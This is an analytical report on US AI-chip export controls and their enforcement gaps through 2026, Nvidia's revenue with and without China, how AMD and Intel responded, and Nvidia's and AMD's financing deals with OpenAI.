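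The bill has become weaker since Nellis first wrote about it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Timed signals are one of about four options that would qualify, and periodic inspections are another. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections on a predictable schedule would give a smuggler time to move chips in or out, which seems right.

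The Act is one of three chip bills that lawmakers have considered adding to the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip restrictions, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the three bills needed and, citing Bloomberg for the timing, that Congress could release the text within days. One of the bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the bills was law when Faisal wrote on 4 December.

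### Chinese companies outside China

Since 17 November 2023, when the October rule took effect, US regulations have required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is elsewhere. For much of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear whether anyone was enforcing the requirement.

In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) explained that, for the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the older requirement from its original place in the regulations to the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it could be taken to have dropped the older requirement too. Morrison Foerster had told clients that the earlier chip controls would remain in force, but this one was now part of the rule that BIS was not enforcing.

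According to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, BIS posted the guidance on a Sunday, and an anonymous paper about the loophole, dated two days earlier, had been circulating in Washington. A BIS spokesperson said the guidance merely clarified requirements in place since 2023. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the loophole "a HUGE problem" and said Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying Blackwell chips at scale.

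An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because a Commerce Department letter already barred it from making such shipments. McGuire could still be right, since the letter applied only to Nvidia, and other companies build and sell servers containing Nvidia's chips.

Nobody has published a count of the chips shipped while the gap was open. One unnamed industry source told Reuters that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands that year. If that is roughly right, the gap mattered far more than the smuggling that prosecutors had brought to court by December 2025. Those cases involved alleged attempts to send China a little over $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. The comparison is uncertain because the larger figure comes from one person and the court cases leave out any smuggling that went undetected.

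The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had, nor did it stop suppliers from servicing those chips. It also did not cover renting.

### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

Renting computing power became a political crisis because of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. Tang reported that Megaspeed supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Separately, it is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal. The technology analyst Nick Patience wrote on 12 November 2026 that the Justice Department was still investigating. Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously".

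The New York Times began reporting in late October on a former Megaspeed executive and on where Nvidia's chips were ending up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November over an affair with the executive, whom media reports described as a suspected Chinese agent. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) noted that the Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports. Reuters later wrote that Huang had admitted the affair. Admitting the affair is not an admission about espionage or chips, and even a proven intelligence operation would not show that Megaspeed had diverted anything.

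Members of Congress from both parties called for tighter limits on China's access to chips before there were any findings, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026), by Aditya Soni and Anhata Rooprai.

On 16 November the administration issued a new rule, effective immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need additional licences, because the government sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the restrictions exempt systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The exemption could matter a good deal, because some of China's largest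 AI developers, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are also in those businesses. The new rule also rescinded the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS said it would.

Nvidia had already begun to restrict its customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported for TechRadar on 7 November that Nvidia was telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Providers could still earn almost half their revenue from Chinese customers.

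Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, before its own investigation had finished. In its announcement, Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, were confident that his return posed no national security risk. The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

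Two days later CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. A sale within the United States is not normally an export, so licences for Southeast Asia would not affect it. CBS described the result as "potential access" for China, a weaker claim than saying that anyone in China had used the chips.

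On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Reuters summarized the report in a story that The Straits Times published as *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The story has a San Francisco dateline but no named reporter, so it cannot be credited to Nellis. Dell and Supermicro, which build the servers, had told buyers that Nvidia would not release their orders. The Financial Times' three sources did not make clear whether the halt was permanent or would last only until the companies worked out how to comply with the new rule. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately respond to Reuters.

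## Jensen Huang's case against the controls, tested on Nvidia's sales and its rivals

Throughout 2025 Jensen Huang argued publicly that the export controls were hurting the United States. He said that China was too large a market to lose, that the controls pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and that the US gains when the world builds AI on American technology. Huang has an obvious interest, since every change he wanted would have let Nvidia sell more chips. But part of his case is about sales and can be checked against Nvidia's quarterly reports.

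No known story with Nellis's byline sets out Huang's argument against the controls. Other Reuters reporters covered his speeches, while Nellis wrote more about the export rules and the money involved.

### What Huang argued

In May 2025, three weeks after the US government restricted the H20, Huang told CNBC that China would probably be a $50 billion market within two or three years. Fortune (2025) quoted him saying it would be "a tremendous loss" for an American company not to serve it, and reported his claim that access would create jobs in the US. The $50 billion was a forecast for the whole market, so Nvidia could expect only part of it.

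Critics in Congress worried more about what Chinese companies would do with the chips than about the size of the market. John Moolenaar, citing an investigation by his committee, said the H20 had "played a significant role in the rise of PRC AI companies like DeepSeek", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia and AMD to resume AI Chip sales to China*. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, so the H20 probably mattered more for running the company's models than for training V3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also weakened the security argument by calling the restrictions a "negotiating chip" in trade talks.

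Huang made his bluntest remarks two weeks later in Taipei, where he called the controls "a failure". Cherney and Lee (2025) reported in *Nvidia says US export controls on AI to China were ‘a failure’* that he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%. (This is Wen-Yee Lee in Taipei, not Nellis's former co-author Jane Lanhee Lee.) Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025) quoted him as saying the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development".

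The fall in market share is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Biden took office 19 months before the first order to Nvidia and some of the decline may have come before the controls. Huang also attacked the assumptions behind the Diffusion Rule, according to The Standard's *Nvidia says US export controls on AI chips to China*. But that rule's new limits were mostly on sales to other countries, so Nvidia's losses in China are little evidence of whether those limits would have worked.

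Chinese buyers' behaviour is a better test. When the US government promised to allow H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese companies scrambled to order them, and CRN Asia reported that ByteDance and Tencent were applying through a list that Nvidia managed. They would have had little reason to if Huawei could already supply enough comparable chips. In 2026, though, China held back H200s that Washington had approved. This fits Huang's warning that China would build a supply chain without American companies. It also suggests that lifting the controls may no longer bring the customers back.

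Huang's claim about American technology depends on software. Programmers write much of the world's AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to rework it for a Huawei chip. So Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia chips stay tied to American tools, while those who switch help Huawei find and fix faults in its tools. The H20 is slower than Nvidia's best chips but runs the same software. "We want the American tech stack to be the global standard," Huang told CNN. The "stack" is the chips and all the software built on them.

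Selling China chips that tie its developers to CUDA also gives those developers computing power. Divyansh Kaushik warned that a million H20s might even let China overtake the US in AI. Huang argues that Chinese companies will develop their own chips if they can't buy American ones, so refusing to sell weakens US leadership. Much depends on how long developing those chips takes. If Huawei could fill the gap within a year, the controls would gain the US very little, but if it needed ten years, they could protect an American lead for most of that time. Huang judges leadership by whose products the world uses, while Kaushik judges it by who has the most capable AI.

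### Nvidia's sales with and without China

The table's figures are in billions of dollars and come from Nvidia's annual reports and its latest quarterly results. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2023 covers most of calendar 2022.

| Period | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue | China revenue | China's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 (to January 2022) | 26.9 | 10.6 | 7.1 | 26% |
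| Fiscal 2023 (to January 2023) | 27.0 | 15.0 | 5.8 | 21% |
| Fiscal 2025 (to January 2025) | 130.5 | 115.2 | 17.1 | 13% |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | 2.4 (licensed data-centre chips only) | 2% |

The China figures are not perfectly comparable. The annual figures include Hong Kong and products such as gaming chips, and Nvidia assigned sales to countries by the customer's billing address. The $2.4 billion for the latest quarter, also reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), excludes those other products.

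Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, while the controls were in force. The company had kept designing chips that the rules allowed, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Nvidia kept the Chinese market during those two years, although the controls may have slowed its growth there.

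By contrast, Nvidia estimated that the H20 restriction of April 2025 had cost it $2.5 billion in H20 sales in one quarter and would cost it $8 billion in the next, according to CRN Asia, in addition to the $5.5 billion charge. It put the total lost revenue at $15 billion. In June it dropped China from its forecasts, according to Rogelberg (2025) in the Fortune article *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*.

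Nvidia's November 2026 forecast again assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres. The company expects total revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter, give or take 3%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That margin of error is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia's revenue from licensed chip sales to China in the previous quarter. Total revenue would rise by about 12%, but because the quarter has an extra week, revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

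So Nvidia can plainly prosper without China, but what the controls cost it is the difference between its actual sales and what it would have sold without them. If Huang's $50 billion forecast was right and Nvidia had kept half of the Chinese market, it would take in another $25 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole company took in during fiscal 2022. That is around 5% of the roughly $463 billion a year Nvidia takes in at its latest pace. With its old 95% share, the loss would be about 10%.

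The cost of the controls to Nvidia also depends on whether it has chips to spare. If it can sell every chip it makes, it can sell those barred from China to other customers, and the controls cost it almost nothing. This was roughly the case in 2026, when even the leading laboratories could not get enough chips. Nvidia has since raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion, and if demand weakens before it uses those supplies, losing sales to China will cost it much more. The H20 was already an exception, because Nvidia had designed it for China and could not simply send its stock elsewhere.

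Nvidia's accounts also cannot show whether the controls are helping to make Huawei a strong competitor, because any damage may not appear until Huawei starts winning customers outside China.

### AMD and Intel

Nvidia's American rivals faced the same rules. When officials stopped AMD from sending its MI250 chip to China in August 2022, AMD told Reuters that it expected no material effect on its business and that it could still ship an older chip, the MI100. It later designed the MI308 for China, as Nvidia had designed the H20, and in April 2025 the government restricted both. AMD warned of charges of up to about $800 million.

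Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) reported in July that Washington had assured both companies of approval. AMD said only that its applications would be "moving forward for review". AMD (2025) reported no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter. It sold about $390 million worth there in the fourth, roughly 1% of the $34.6 billion in revenue that AMD (2026) announced for the year.

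Intel sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia but responded to the 2022 rule in the same way. Its Gaudi 2 chip has 24 network ports of 100 gigabits per second each. Together they carry 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, which is exactly the rule's limit. In July 2023 Intel launched a Chinese version with 21 ports, which carry 525 gigabytes per second.

According to the Financial Times, Intel also told Chinese customers that under the 2025 restriction a chip would need a licence if its memory speed reached 1,400 gigabytes per second, its connection speed reached 1,100, or the two together reached 1,700. The government had not published these limits. The H20's memory speed, about 4,000 gigabytes per second, is well over the limit, so the government had evidently begun to restrict memory speed too.

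The export rules applied to Nvidia, AMD and Intel, so Nvidia did not lose its Chinese customers to the other two. Most of the business it lost could go only to Chinese suppliers, which supports Huang's point about Huawei. Outside China, Nvidia and AMD competed for some of the same customers, and both offered the largest of them unusual financial terms.

### OpenAI's deal with Nvidia

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and supply it with millions of chips. *Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI as AI datacenter competition intensifies* (Bajwa, Seetharaman and Nellis, 2025) described two linked transactions, in which OpenAI would pay cash for the chips and Nvidia would pay cash for OpenAI shares. A longer Reuters version, which RTÉ reprinted as *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI*, added that the shares were non-voting and that OpenAI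 could spend the money on Nvidia's chips.

The companies had signed only a letter of intent. It covered Nvidia systems needing at least 10 gigawatts of power, enough for more than eight million American homes. Nvidia would invest in stages "as the new NVIDIA systems are deployed", starting with $10 billion once the two sides reached a binding agreement.

Nellis examined the deal's arithmetic in *More questions than answers in Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal* (2025). Huang had said that a data centre costs about $50 billion per gigawatt, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. Nvidia was offering $10 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI had not said where it would get the other $40 billion. The companies also had not said when Nvidia would invest the full $100 billion or at what valuation. OpenAI was then worth $500 billion, so the first $10 billion would buy about 2% of it. If the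 valuation doubled, the same amount would buy only 1%.

Stacy Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst who had called Nvidia's 2022 losses manageable, told Reuters that the deal would fuel "circular" concerns. The worry is that Nvidia is funding purchases of its own products, which makes demand look stronger than it is. By Huang's figures, Nvidia's money could cover at most $10 billion of every $35 billion OpenAI spent on Nvidia products, or 29%. OpenAI would have to raise the rest elsewhere.

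Nellis also asked whether OpenAI's competitors, such as Anthropic, would still get Nvidia chips, and whether AMD would have a viable chance of selling to AI companies. Antitrust lawyer Andre Barlow made a similar point in Bajwa, Sriram and colleagues (2025), *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI*, whose credit line includes Nellis. In a separate Reuters story by Jody Godoy, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that every customer would remain a top priority "with or without any equity stake".

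Nvidia's proposed $100 billion investment in OpenAI never happened. By February 2026 it had stalled because of concerns inside Nvidia, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Nvidia's proposed $100bn OpenAI investment stalls on concerns* (Pattanaik, 2026). Huang called reports that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense" (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia CEO denies 'nonsense' report he's unhappy with OpenAI*). But in March he said that investing $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", because OpenAI planned to go public. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) put Nvidia's contribution at $30 billion.

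*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected with a planned OpenAI data centre in Ohio. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build the site and lease it to OpenAI for up to 20 years. Nvidia will support some of the lease and power payments, and will cover part of the value of the finished buildings and equipment if OpenAI defaults. These guarantees help SB Energy borrow. Nvidia will supply all the AI chips for the first phase of the site.

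The guarantee would cost Nvidia little unless something went wrong. If OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia would have to pay just as one of its largest customers stopped buying, and probably while other AI companies were cutting back too. Nvidia could survive paying the maximum, which is about five months of profit at the rate in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Investors were still nervous, and Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in July on reports of a larger guarantee, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Huang rejected the criticism and said Nvidia was securing long-lived sites that could take each new generation of its chips.

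The first gigawatt of the 2025 plan was due to start operating in the second half of 2026 on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Those systems are now running at several cloud companies, including Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI. The first 800 megawatts at the Ohio site will not open until 2028.

These arrangements also matter when judging Nvidia's success without China. Its sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the latest quarter. Nvidia has invested in some of the data-centre operators that buy its chips. A Chinese internet company paying cash for H20s would have been a safer customer than a start-up that needs Nvidia's help to borrow.

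### OpenAI's deal with AMD

AMD got the opportunity Nellis had asked about two weeks earlier when it agreed on 6 October 2025 to supply OpenAI with chips for six gigawatts of data centres. Max Cherney wrote the Reuters story with help from Seetharaman and Bajwa, and Nellis was not credited.

AMD, by contrast, is giving its customer a stake in the company. Cherney explained that OpenAI received a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, nearly 10% of the company, at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total. OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages as it takes delivery of chips, and AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600. The shares had closed at about $165 on the Friday before.

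The warrant is in effect a discount that AMD's other shareholders pay for, since their stakes shrink when OpenAI gets new shares. OpenAI's shares would be worth $96 billion at $600 each, and AMD expected more than $100 billion in new revenue over four years from OpenAI and the customers that followed it, so the discount could be very large. But it would reach that size only if AMD's value more than tripled, which would still leave the other shareholders far better off. They seemed to like the deal. Reuters' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI, shares surge over 34%* (2025) reported that the announcement added about $80 billion to AMD's market value.

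This deal has held up better than Nvidia's. AMD has begun shipping the MI450, the chip it promised OpenAI, and in February 2026 it gave Meta a warrant of the same size. AMD recorded a $1.1 billion charge for the two warrants in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). The charge was non-cash, and neither customer had earned any shares by 26 September. AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, so the charges grow as its share price rises. At the 3 November price of about $484, OpenAI's full allotment would be worth $77 billion.

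TensorWave, an American cloud company, will provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. Deliveries should run from the first half of 2027 to early 2028, according to TMTPost's *TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施*.

The warrants may not be the main reason customers are buying. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the warrants had helped with some sales but that companies badly wanted a serious alternative to Nvidia (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*). AMD's data-centre revenue nearly doubled to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Nvidia's was almost 13 times as large.
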